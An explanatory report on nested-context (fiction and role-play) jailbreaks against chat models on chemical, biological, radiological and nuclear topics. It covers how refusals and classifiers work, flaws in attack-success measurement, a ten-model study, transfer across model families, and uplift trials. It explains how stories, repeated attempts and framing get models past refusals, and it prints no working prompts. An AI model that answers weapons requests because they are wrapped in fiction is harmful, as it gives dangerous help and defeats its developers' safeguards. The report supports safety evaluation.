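# Nested-context jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, and why they transfer across models

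## Jailbreaks, nested framing and the safeguards they test

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI language model that gets past its safeguards. Companies train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to decline some requests, and a jailbreak changes the wording or setting of such a request until the model answers it. In nested-context framing, a long-used type of jailbreak, the user asks for a story, a role-play or a simulated world and includes the forbidden request as part of the plot.

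Developers count help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons among the worst things their models could give, so it is a serious problem that refusals on those topics can fail when a request is set inside a story. Another problem is that one framing often works on models from several unrelated companies. Both problems stem from how models come to refuse.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

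In pre-training, a developer runs a very large body of text through a language model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output, until the model predicts the next piece of text well. This process doesn't teach the model to decline requests, but the model does learn a great deal, some of it hazardous. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, notes that a model whose training data includes virology papers may be better at potentially harmful biology. Developers can filter out such papers, but filtering is costly and error-prone, and it also removes useful biology.

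Models learn to refuse afterwards, in post-training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build the largest models, describes the usual methods in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). Developers first collect examples of the behaviour they want, including refusals of weapons requests and helpful answers to harmless ones, and train the model to imitate them. They then ask people to choose between answers to the same question and use the choices as a reward signal, which makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Some companies have another AI system do part of the judging, following written principles. Many also use adversarial training, in which they build attacks that make the model fail and train it to handle them properly.

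All of this changes what the model does with its knowledge but leaves most of the knowledge in place. OpenAI's tests give a rough idea of how much knowledge refusals can hide. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for OpenAI's current flagship model, Astra scored 63.33% on 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on know-how behind biological threats. When OpenAI counted every refusal and every deliberately incomplete answer as correct, the score rose to 90.00%, a difference of 16 questions. The test doesn't show how many of those 16 Astra would have got right, so OpenAI treats the higher score as an upper bound.

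Adversarial training is also limited by its need for examples of failure to train on. Bengio and colleagues describe the result as a game of cat and mouse, and they cite one project that crowd-sourced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. However, OpenAI reports that Astra had high refusal rates on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, half of them written by an attacking model that was not used to produce Astra's training data. This is some evidence that refusal training can carry over to attacks the developer did not train against, although it comes from the developer itself.

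### The layers around the model

Developers of commercial chatbots usually add safety classifiers around the trained model to recognise and block harmful exchanges. A safety classifier is either a separate model or a small probe that reads the main model's internal computations. It can check the question before the model answers, the answer before the user sees it, or both together. Developers can train a classifier from written rules about which content to allow and which to block.

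Other safeguards apply to the whole account. In abuse monitoring, a company looks for patterns that no single message would reveal, such as repeated probing around one sensitive subject, and can then restrict or close the account. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. OpenAI has trained Astra so that its refusals can become more cautious for users the company has flagged as high-risk. Access controls apply even earlier, as when a company verifies identities or releases a new model to a small group first.

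The Frontier Model Forum justifies stacking safeguards on the grounds that they fail in different ways. Suppose, for illustration, that refusal training, a classifier on the question and a classifier on the answer each miss one harmful request in ten. If the misses are independent, one request in 1,000 gets past all three. But if a story that misleads the model also tends to mislead both classifiers, the misses tend to fall on the same requests, and the combined rate rises towards one in ten. A main task for any experiment on nested framing is therefore to establish whether a fictional frame defeats one layer or several at once.

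Many published tests don't show whether a jailbreak would work against a deployed product. OpenAI ran its jailbreak evaluations of Astra without the classifiers it uses in production, and it notes that the results measure only one layer of its safeguards. A jailbreak that succeeds in those tests might still fail in the product. By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine without the developer's classifiers or account checks. Further training can also remove the model's refusals, and the developer cannot recall the weights.

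### What nested-context framing is

Nested-context framing places a request inside one or more layers of fiction, role-play or simulation. For example, suppose a restaurant gives its chat assistant the recipe for the house soup and tells it to keep the recipe private. The assistant politely refuses a customer who asks for the recipe. Another customer asks for a short play in which a cook teaches an apprentice to make the soup. If the assistant includes the real quantities, the customer has a recipe that works just as well outside the play. The framing is called "nested" because it can have further layers, such as a play within the play.

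The first formal description of the technique was the 2023 paper *DeepInception*, and later researchers often use that name for the whole class.

Other jailbreaks put the request in a cipher or a language that is rare in the training data, or split the task into innocent-looking pieces. Nested framing can leave the request readable and complete but changes what it appears to be for. This is hard to defend against because people often ask chat models for fiction. Novelists write about poisonings and nuclear accidents, and a model that declined every such scene would be useless to them, so developers have to distinguish stories that mention a weapon from stories that contain working instructions. In *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) found that most of the ten commercial models they tested did this badly, giving far more harmful answers to nested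 requests than to direct ones.

### Universal and transferable jailbreaks

People often use "universal" for two different properties of a powerful jailbreak. Strictly, a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful questions in a domain. A jailbreak is transferable if it was found on one model and also works on another. The table below uses invented results for ten forbidden questions on three models.

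| Jailbreak | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Universal? | Transferable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Yes, on Model 1 | No |
| B | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | No | Yes |
| C | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | Yes | Yes |

Jailbreak A gets one model to answer nearly any question but fails on the others. Its discovery is an emergency for one company, which can fix the fault. Jailbreak B gets all three models to answer the same single question, which reveals something they have in common, but it would be almost useless to a person who needed answers to a long series of questions. Universality matters so much for weapons topics because of this need for many answers. Nested framing may well be both universal and transferable, since a story can hold many different questions and need not depend on the quirks of one model, but this has to be measured.

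*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a transfer attack as one where L₀, the system used to construct the jailbreak, differs from L, the system under test. When the two are the same, the paper calls it a "direct attack". This term is easy to confuse with "direct request", which is the forbidden question asked plainly, without a jailbreak. Experiments use direct requests as the baseline.

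### What an attack success rate measures

Nearly every finding about jailbreaks is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a judge scores as harmful compliance. The judge may be a person, a language model with a scoring guide, or a crude program that looks for certain words. The ASR depends on the model being tested, but at least as much on who or what judges, how many answers the tester collects for each request, and how bad an answer must be to count.

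In this invented example, a tester sends a model five forbidden requests, three times each, and a judge scores every answer from 0 (a refusal) to 10 (complete and specific help).

| Request | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

One laboratory counts a request as a success if any of its three answers scores 5 or more. Requests 1, 3 and 4 qualify, so it reports an ASR of 60%. Another laboratory uses the same fifteen answers from the same model but applies the cut-off only to the first answer to each request. Only request 3 qualifies, so it reports 20%. If it raises the cut-off to 7, it reports 0%.

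Repeated sampling quickly raises the chance that a request succeeds at least once. If a request succeeds with probability p on a single try, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to a published comparison in which a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an established rival 31%. The new method had 392 answers per request, while the rival had one. At 392 tries, a request that succeeds one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study and, without any jailbreak, put each one 50 times to an older open-weight model, Llama 2 7B, at a setting that makes its answers more random. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had reached 88%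 on that model, with a somewhat different judge.

A best-of-K rate is a legitimate measure because an attacker can try again. OpenAI accounts for this in one of its tests of Astra, where the model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it withstands all n. But it is a mistake to compare a best-of-K rate with a single-try rate and attribute the gap to a difference between the jailbreaks.

Judges make errors too, and their errors can differ from one kind of prompt to another. Let α be the true share of harmful answers, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge correctly flags, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. For one answer per request, the expected result is

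ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In an invented example, the true share of harmful answers is 30% (α = 0.3) for both direct and nested requests, and a judge catches 90% of the harmful answers in both cases. On plain answers, the judge wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, so the measured rate is about 31%. On stories with sinister laboratories and vague chemistry, it wrongly flags 40% of the harmless ones, so the measured rate is 55%. The nested framing appears to nearly double the rate of harmful answers, even though the true rate is the same. This mechanism is plausible, since Chouldechova and colleagues cite research in which fabricated content in a model's answers misled commonly used judges into recording successes.

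Results also depend on which requests are tested. The same authors reviewed ten "harmful" prompts about political activities in that study of 17 methods and found one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly fine. A high success rate on such a list is weak evidence about a model's safety. Tests on weapons topics are prone to this problem because many questions about pathogens or reactors are also textbook questions.

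*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier work that small evaluations give wide confidence intervals. This matters most when successes are rare. A tester who makes 100 attempts without success can rule out only a true success rate above roughly 3%, at 95% confidence. At a rate of 3%, someone who tried 50 times would have a 78% chance of at least one success.

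### Why CBRN requests get stricter safeguards

Most of what chat models decline to do would harm a few people at a time, but a successful biological attack could harm very many, so a developer cannot wait for the first case before patching the model. The danger may also grow as models gain tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that combining AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks, with specialised biological software may give people capabilities that tests of either one alone would miss.

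Despite the severity of the potential harm, refusing everything near the subject would also block useful work, because the knowledge is dual-use. The understanding of pathogens that helps a model assist with vaccines could also help someone modify a dangerous pathogen. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a question about weaknesses in national plans for biological threats, which a public-health student and an attacker might word identically. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), an interview with the biologist and policy researcher Steph Guerra, gives quicker drug discovery and new treatments for cancer and Alzheimer's disease as examples of the hoped-for benefits. Each wrongly blocked question sacrifices some of that benefit. Developers accept more of these errors for biology than for most other subjects, but only up to a limit.

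OpenAI's published Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches "High" if it can give novices meaningful assistance in creating known severe threats. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. The thresholds are based on uplift, the ability a person gains from the model beyond what other available tools would give. Astra exceeded OpenAI's indicative marks on three of four tests for High and on none of the four for Critical, and the company treats it as High as a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies the same designation to all three models of the preceding family, including the most cost-efficient one.

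Other companies name their risk tiers differently. Kumar and colleagues tabulated the frameworks in 2025 and found CBRN risk at or near the top of almost every scale. Anthropic places it under AI Safety Levels 3 and 4, and Google calls it a "Critical Capability Level". These tiers have had practical effects. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. This is an unusual burden of proof, since the developers acted without having demonstrated the danger.

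The thresholds concern what a model can do, whereas a jailbreak test measures how often its safeguards let users access that ability. Kumar and colleagues complain that the frameworks specify the outcome to prevent without giving verifiable metrics for a model's propensity to cause it. Bengio and colleagues find that such frameworks rarely contain explicit quantitative risk thresholds.

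## A 2025 test of ten models on CBRN requests

In the second quarter of 2025, Kumar and colleagues gave ten commercial models the same CBRN requests in three forms: plainly, in disguise and inside a nested role-play. The team works at Enkrypt AI, which sells security products for AI systems, and presented the study that year at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The developers have all released newer models since, so later tests give a better idea of current models than the success rates below.

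### Three versions of every request

Four of the models came from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of GPT-4.1), two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4), two from Meta (Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout), and one each from Cohere (Command A) and Mistral (Mistral Small).

The team generated 200 new prompts, 50 for each of the four CBRN fields. These were split equally among requests for facts, explanations of a process, new ideas and guidance on synthesis. The team gave each prompt to each model in direct, obfuscated and nested forms. Obfuscation disguises the text so that a keyword filter no longer recognises it, but the meaning can still be recovered.

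Another 180 prompts came from *FORTRESS*, a public test set that Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) built at the company Scale AI. They cover CBRN weapons and, in 65 cases, explosives. Experienced red-teamers, people who attack models to find weaknesses, had already written jailbreak tactics, including role-play, into the prompts. Kumar and colleagues' "direct" version of a FORTRESS prompt is therefore the original prompt, unchanged, with those tactics still in it.

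With 380 prompts, three versions and ten models, the study covers 11,400 answers. Two raters labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and the team settled disagreements by arbitration. The raters' agreement was 0.87 on the kappa scale, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate that chance would produce. If chance alone would make the raters agree on half the answers, a kappa of 0.87 means that they agreed on 93.5%. That is high, but kappa measures consistency. Two raters who both treat any grim story as unsafe will agree with each other and still be wrong.

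### How far the success rates rose

The table gives the median success rate across the ten models for each version.

| Prompts | Direct | Obfuscated | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 new prompts | 33.8% | 51.5% | 86.0% |
| FORTRESS, adversarial prompts | 60.3% | 63.5% | 81.1% |

On the new prompts, nested framing raised the median by 52 percentage points. On the FORTRESS prompts it added only 21, probably because many of those prompts already contained a tactic that overcame refusals.

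Kumar and colleagues report p < 0.001 for every comparison between versions except direct against obfuscated FORTRESS prompts, where p = 0.78. If the test paired the ten models' rates, an exact two-sided version could not give p < 0.001, because its smallest possible p-value is 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.002. They may have used a one-sided test or paired individual prompts instead.

The increases for some models are far too large to be sampling noise. GPT-4.1 went from 27% on direct requests to 84% on nested ones, and Llama 4 Maverick went from 17% to 86%. With 200 prompts, the 95% margin of error on these rates is about five or six points either way.

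The models also differed greatly. Attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4 between 2% and 28% of the time, depending on the type of attack, and against Mistral Small between 89% and 96% of the time. The study's abstract gives the range as 2% to 96%, from the best model's lowest rate to the worst model's highest. Its conclusion gives 13% to 94%, the two models' overall rates. This is the fairer comparison of the models because the first range also includes differences between attacks.

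### Do the safeguards only match surface patterns?

Kumar and colleagues infer from the gap between direct and nested requests that safeguards depend on "superficial pattern matching", mainly keyword filters, and do not detect harmful intent. The study can't confirm this hypothesis because the team examined only the models' answers, not the inside of any model or filter.

The keyword version of the hypothesis fits the paper's own results badly. A keyword filter should fail more often on obfuscated requests, which hide the words, than on nested requests, which can leave them visible. But on the new prompts, the median attack success rate was lower for obfuscated requests (51.5%) than for nested ones (86.0%). The obfuscated rate may understate how often the disguise got past the safeguards, because some models may have failed to decode a request and produced something irrelevant, which the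 raters counted as safe.

FORTRESS also helps check whether safeguards respond to more than the topic, because it pairs each harmful prompt with a benign one on the same general topic. A filter that reacts to topic words would tend to block both. Knight and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 refused only 2.55% of the benign prompts, yet its average risk score on the harmful ones was 28.89 out of 100, below the mean of 42.35 for all 26 models they tested. Its safeguards evidently responded to more than the topic. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a larger test set in English and Korean, allows a stricter check because its benign prompts deliberately use similar keywords to the harmful ones.

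There is also evidence that the models sometimes detected the harm and answered anyway. One category of unsafe answer in the study by Kumar and colleagues gives harmful instructions together with a warning, which shows that the model had identified the content as dangerous. Nested requests typically turned refusals into answers of this kind or into harmful answers without a warning.

A broader version of the hypothesis could still be true. Refusal training may teach a model to decline requests that resemble its training examples, so that it answers a request in an unfamiliar form even when all the alarming words are present. Testing this would require varying the story while keeping the request fixed, or studying the model's internal computations. Later work on why fiction weakens refusal does some of both.

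### What counted as a success

The study counted an answer as unsafe if it gave harmful content, with or without a warning, or if it only repeated or closely paraphrased harmful content from the prompt. An answer of the last kind teaches the user nothing, yet it counts as much as a full set of instructions. Nested requests are especially likely to produce such answers, because a story has to restate its premise. The shift towards the other two kinds of answer suggests that repetition was not the main cause of the rise, but a safe-or-unsafe label can't show how much it contributed. The label also doesn't measure whether an answer would have been of practical use, which is harder to judge.

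The formula for judge error can be used to estimate how much mislabelling would produce the whole effect. Suppose that GPT-4.1's true rate of harmful answers was 27% for both nested and direct requests, and that the raters labelled every harmful answer unsafe. To reach a measured rate of 84%, they would also have had to label 78% of the harmless stories unsafe. Careful raters would not do this by accident, but they could do it by following a rule that treats most fiction about weapons as a violation. The content of the rule therefore matters more here than the raters' skill.

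The results on benign prompts raise the same worry. Benign twins are normally used to detect excessive refusals. The version of *FORTRESS* in the evaluation library Inspect Evals, for example, runs the harmful and benign sets separately and scores the benign one only for refusals. Kumar and colleagues instead report an attack success rate for the benign prompts too, and nested framing doubled it. It is unclear what "success" means when the model ought to answer. If the raters judged the content of each answer, the benign prompts would be a control group. Plain, harmless questions should almost never produce harmful answers, so nearly every answer the raters flagged would be a false alarm. A doubling would then mean either that stories trigger more false alarms or that the role-play led models to produce harmful content on harmless subjects. Either effect would also contribute to the rise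 on the weapons prompts.

The number of benign answers is uncertain too. Kumar and colleagues describe the FORTRESS material as 180 pairs, but testing both halves of every pair would have produced 16,800 answers, not 11,400.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) provide some of the strongest evidence that the scoring rule can determine the result. They put 50 general harmful requests to three small open-weight models and had three automated judges score the answers. The table combines the three models' results, so each cell covers 150 cases.

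| Judge | Direct | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase | 12.7% | 66.0% |
| A classifier trained on human preferences between answers | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| A language model that scores how specific and convincing the answer is | 8.0% | 37.3% |

Two of the judges labeled far more answers harmful when requests were nested, while the third labeled no answers to nested requests harmful. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for the answers, so they could not tell which judge was right. The human raters at Enkrypt AI would have avoided the crudest mistakes of keyword matching, but they still had to apply one definition of harm.

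FORTRESS uses a finer measure. Each prompt has four to seven yes-or-no questions about specific harmful details that a person couldn't easily find elsewhere, and the score is the share of questions that a panel of three models answers with yes. On the full set of 500 prompts, GPT-4.1 scored 57.18 and Llama 4 Maverick 41.89. These numbers aren't comparable with the success rates above, because the full set also covers terrorism and fraud and includes many tactics besides role-play. With a similar rubric for their nested requests, Kumar and colleagues could have separated sinister stories that contain real instructions from those that don't.

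### Single attempts and undisclosed prompts

Each model answered each version of a prompt once, at temperature zero, a setting that removes nearly all randomness. This makes the results easier to reproduce. But Kumar and colleagues imagine a motivated attacker who has technical skills but no expertise in weapons, and who knows how to rephrase a request. The test represents this attacker poorly, because such a person would also try again.

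Like Chouldechova and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of persistence on Llama 2 7B. On the first try, their language-model judge scored none of the 50 direct requests as a success. When they sent each unchanged request 100 times at an ordinary level of randomness, the same judge scored half of the requests as successes. The rates in the Enkrypt AI study therefore probably understate what a persistent user could get, for both direct and nested requests. The gap between the two might shrink with more attempts, because the median of 86% for nested requests can rise by only 14 points.

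The team told the developers about its findings before publication. It reasonably keeps its 200 prompts secret to prevent misuse, but outsiders therefore can't check whether the prompts were really harmful. On the 160-prompt set that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised for including harmless requests, success rates without any jailbreak ran from 31% to 52%. The new test's median of 33.8% on direct requests could likewise reflect weak safeguards or some fairly innocent prompts, especially as a quarter of its prompts asked only for facts.

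Researchers can address this without publishing the prompts. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) had four newer models judge whether its test prompts were harmful. In every weapons category, each model classified as harmful or blocked at least 35 of the 36 prompts. But publishing prompts makes independent checks easier. When the maintainers of Inspect Evals reran part of FORTRESS on GPT-4.1 mini, they got a risk score of 58.5, close to the published 59.40.

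Replication would be particularly valuable here because Enkrypt AI sells tools for attacking and securing language models, and alarming success rates help to sell them. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but the company's publicity is careless with numbers. Its web page for *A red team study on CBRN capabilities among frontier models* lists success rates of 81.7% for role-play ("persona-based") attacks and 38.2% for direct requests, with models ranging from 18.9% to 84.3%. The press release, reproduced in CIO Influence's *Enkrypt AI Releases Groundbreaking CBRN Red Teaming Study*, repeats that range but lists Claude Opus 4 at 14.3%, below the supposed minimum. It also names a different Mistral model, Magistral Medium, so these figures may come from a separate run. In both versions, role-play more than doubles the success rate.

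### The same framing on different model families

The strongest finding is that models from unrelated companies failed in much the same way. Llama 4 Maverick was ten points stricter than GPT-4.1 on direct requests, but the two were within two points of each other on nested ones. The technique is older than all the tested models, so its inventors cannot have tuned it to them, which makes it a transfer attack.

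However, the ten models come from five developers, and models from one developer probably share much of their training, so they are not ten independent cases. Mistral Small also adds little to the case for nested framing, because it hardly refused at all. Every type of attack succeeded against it at least 89% of the time, so a story could raise that rate by at most 11 points.

Claude Opus 4 is the clearest exception, and the study doesn't show why. The team reached every model through an online interface, so the results don't separate a model's own refusals from any filters the provider ran. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, note that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections. According to Anthropic, those protections included measures aimed narrowly at CBRN weapons, with an initial focus on biology. Filters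 may have stopped some nested requests that the model itself would have answered. But filters aimed mainly at biology could hardly account for the whole result, since three-quarters of the new prompts concerned other weapons.

Kumar and colleagues report success rates for each model but not which requests succeeded on which models, so the rates give only a minimum for the overlap. If 84% of the nested requests succeeded on GPT-4.1 and 86% of the same requests succeeded on Llama 4 Maverick, at least 70% must have succeeded on both. For direct requests, with rates of 27% and 17%, the overlap could be zero. The shared vulnerability to nested requests could come from similar training data, similar refusal training or a general feature of how language models handle fiction, and success rates alone are not enough to tell which.

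## Whether a jailbroken answer gives usable help

The median success rate of 86% for nested requests in the Enkrypt AI study measures how often the models complied, whether or not their answers would have helped anyone. In the earlier soup recipe example, the cook in the play might boast about the soup without giving quantities, give the wrong ones, or recite a recipe from a popular cookbook. In each case, the assistant has disobeyed the restaurant without making the customer any better off.

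An answer gives uplift only if it is correct, specific enough to act on, and goes beyond what a search engine would have found. The user also has to be able to carry it out. Most studies test only some of these conditions.

### From refusal phrases to rubrics

Keyword matching, which looks only for refusal phrases, greatly overestimates the success of jailbreaks that translate a request into a language rare in the training data. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of judges, it gave these jailbreaks a success rate of 96.0%, while the language-model judge gave them 2.7%. The team read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

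The language-model judge follows scoring rules from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, who had run into the same problem two years earlier. They tried to reproduce a published success rate of 43% for a translation jailbreak against GPT-4 and got answers that were mostly vacuous or incoherent. In their method, a language model decides whether an answer is a refusal (1 if so, 0 if not), then rates how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1,

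score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A refusal always scores 0. An answer with full marks for specificity but only 0.25 for convincingness scores 0.625.

To check the method, Souly and colleagues hired five people to rate 1,361 answers from four models under 17 jailbreaks. On a scale of 0 to 1, matching refusal phrases overestimated the human scores by 0.484 on average, while the new method overestimated them by 0.012. Phrase matching also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. Its rank correlation with the human ranking was −0.394, compared with 0.846 for the new method.

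A convincing answer can still be wrong. The test also can't detect uplift, because Souly and colleagues chose questions that anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour. This makes the answers easy to check and safe to publish, but even a perfect score shows only that the model provided public information.

More recent graders compare a jailbroken answer with what the model could have given. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this when it pays people to attack its safeguards. Language models write a rubric of details for each of eight CBRN questions, then count how many of those details an answer contains. The answer counts as harmful if it contains at least half as many as the answer of a model without safeguards.

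This standard rises with the model's ability, so a vague answer from a strong model no longer passes. But it treats all details as equally important, so a bread recipe that leaves out the yeast can score the same as one that leaves out the serving suggestions. It also compares the answer with the unguarded model's, not with public sources. FORTRESS comes closer to measuring uplift in this respect because its questions cover details that are hard to find elsewhere.

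### How much ability a jailbreak costs

Few people are qualified to check whether an answer about weapons is correct. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained versions of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, to refuse maths or biology questions, then used eight jailbreaks to make the models answer. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's existing refusals and reworded school maths problems to be about bombs or other alarming subjects. They kept only the problems that the model could solve when reworded to be about harmless subjects such as unicorns, so that strange wording alone would not explain errors in the jailbroken answers.

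They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the model's accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

jailbreak tax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil.

BaseUtil is the share of questions that the original model gets right. JailUtil is the share that the jailbroken model gets right among those it answers, so refusals don't count against it.

The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, and it had no clear relationship to how often a jailbreak worked. A high success rate can therefore be misleading. If a model normally gets 90 of 100 questions right, a jailbreak that always gets an answer but has a 90% tax yields nine correct answers, while one that gets only 30 answers but has no tax yields 27. The first is also worse for the attacker because a novice may not be able to tell which nine of the 100 answers are correct, whereas a refusal is obvious.

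Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar spread on a newer model, Claude Opus 4. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the model normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under another. If each score is treated as the accuracy of the answers given, the formula above gives taxes of about 56% and 34%. These figures understate the damage because guessing among four options would score 25%. The first jailbreak removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

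An attacker will prefer a jailbreak that leaves the model able to answer, so it would be a mistake to average the two and conclude that jailbreaks roughly halve a model's ability. Cunningham and colleagues likewise infer from the variation that if one jailbreak can preserve much more ability than another, attackers can probably find others that preserve even more.

Direct evidence for this concern was available by May 2026. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless science questions, mostly in biology. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%, and even when jailbroken it outscored Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five sets. The team tried ten ways of eliciting each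 answer and kept the best result, which favors the attacker.

Jailbreaks based on role-play or injected instructions, the methods in the study most similar to nested framing, typically reduce performance by less than 10% on every model except Haiku. Ciphers reduce it more, probably because the model also has to decode them. A story can leave the question in plain language, so nested framing plausibly reduces performance only slightly on strong models, although the study doesn't measure this separately.

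Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from capability. The jailbreak tax was about as large for the largest Llama 3.1 model as for the smaller ones. The choice of jailbreaks may explain part of the disagreement, because 19 of the 28 in the later study were ciphers, which stronger models decode better, and the earlier study used no ciphers. The later study also tested only one company's models, so the trend might not hold for others.

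Even a small loss of accuracy can matter in a long task. Suppose a model normally gets each step of a ten-step project right 95% of the time, and nobody corrects its errors. It completes the whole project correctly about 60% of the time. If a jailbreak reduces its accuracy on each step by 7.7%, that falls to about 27%. Zhu and colleagues found larger losses on questions that needed more reasoning, and an average loss of 40% in a preliminary test where the model acted as an agent. They still advise developers not to cite lost ability as evidence that a model is safe to release unless the developers have tested that particular model, jailbreak and task.

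### A laboratory trial with novices

The jailbreak tax measures what the model can still do, but not what a person can do with its answers. The best evidence on the latter is a randomised trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial ran from June to August 2025, so it predates all 2026 models.

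The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They worked for eight weeks on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Each task came with a goal but no instructions. Half could use the internet without AI tools, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so someone who had to jailbreak the same models would probably have got no more help than the participants did.

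The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is well within chance (P = 0.759), but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

AI help may have had a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When the team pooled all five tasks after the fact, it estimated that AI help multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI help could therefore slightly lower the success rate or more than double it, though a benefit is more likely than not.

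The participants' difficulties also help explain why good answers on a test may not lead to success in the lab. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents for one task. People with AI models asked for materials sooner, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone work teaches manual technique better than text does. Heavier use of the models didn't predict success at growing cells.

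Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and users may become better at getting help from them. The trial also supplied the laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, so it can't show whether a novice could have organised the whole project alone.

### Amazon's test for uplift

Amazon researchers measured uplift in all four CBRN fields, but only on paper. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets criteria for who should take part, which threats to cover and how large an improvement must be to count. The researchers then tested an unreleased model with 527 people who had little training in the relevant field.

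One group wrote plans using ordinary internet search and revised them with the model the next day. A second group used only internet search and did no revision, and a third had access to the model from the start. Experts rated each plan's accuracy, completeness and chance of success without knowing whether the model had been involved. This design separates generative uplift, where the model helps to create a plan, from revisionist uplift, where it helps to improve an existing one.

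The model counted as giving "material uplift" only if at least one measure improved in both comparisons, by at least 10% of the measure's range and by a statistically significant amount after correction for multiple tests. The experts separately judged whether the model's instructions were as good as an expert teacher's.

| Field | Plans made with the model | Rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
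|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 90 | 69% | No |
| Biological | 94 | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 78 | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 91 | 26% | No |

The chemical result shows that a good answer can fail to give uplift. The experts rated most of the plans expert-level for instruction, but the model didn't improve the plans enough over internet search to meet the criteria. A jailbreak study that graded only the quality of the instructions would have reported a serious failure in both the chemical and the radiological fields.

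A model marked "No" in the table may still have given some help, because the rule is strict and, with about 45 people in most groups, smaller improvements could fail to reach significance. The revision test could instead overstate a model's help. No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from having more time. Requiring uplift in both comparisons guards against this error but makes real uplift easier to miss.

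Amazon then added training against the radiological problem and updated its content filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they retested it. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts' estimates of success remain untested.

### Trials of older models and assessments of newer ones

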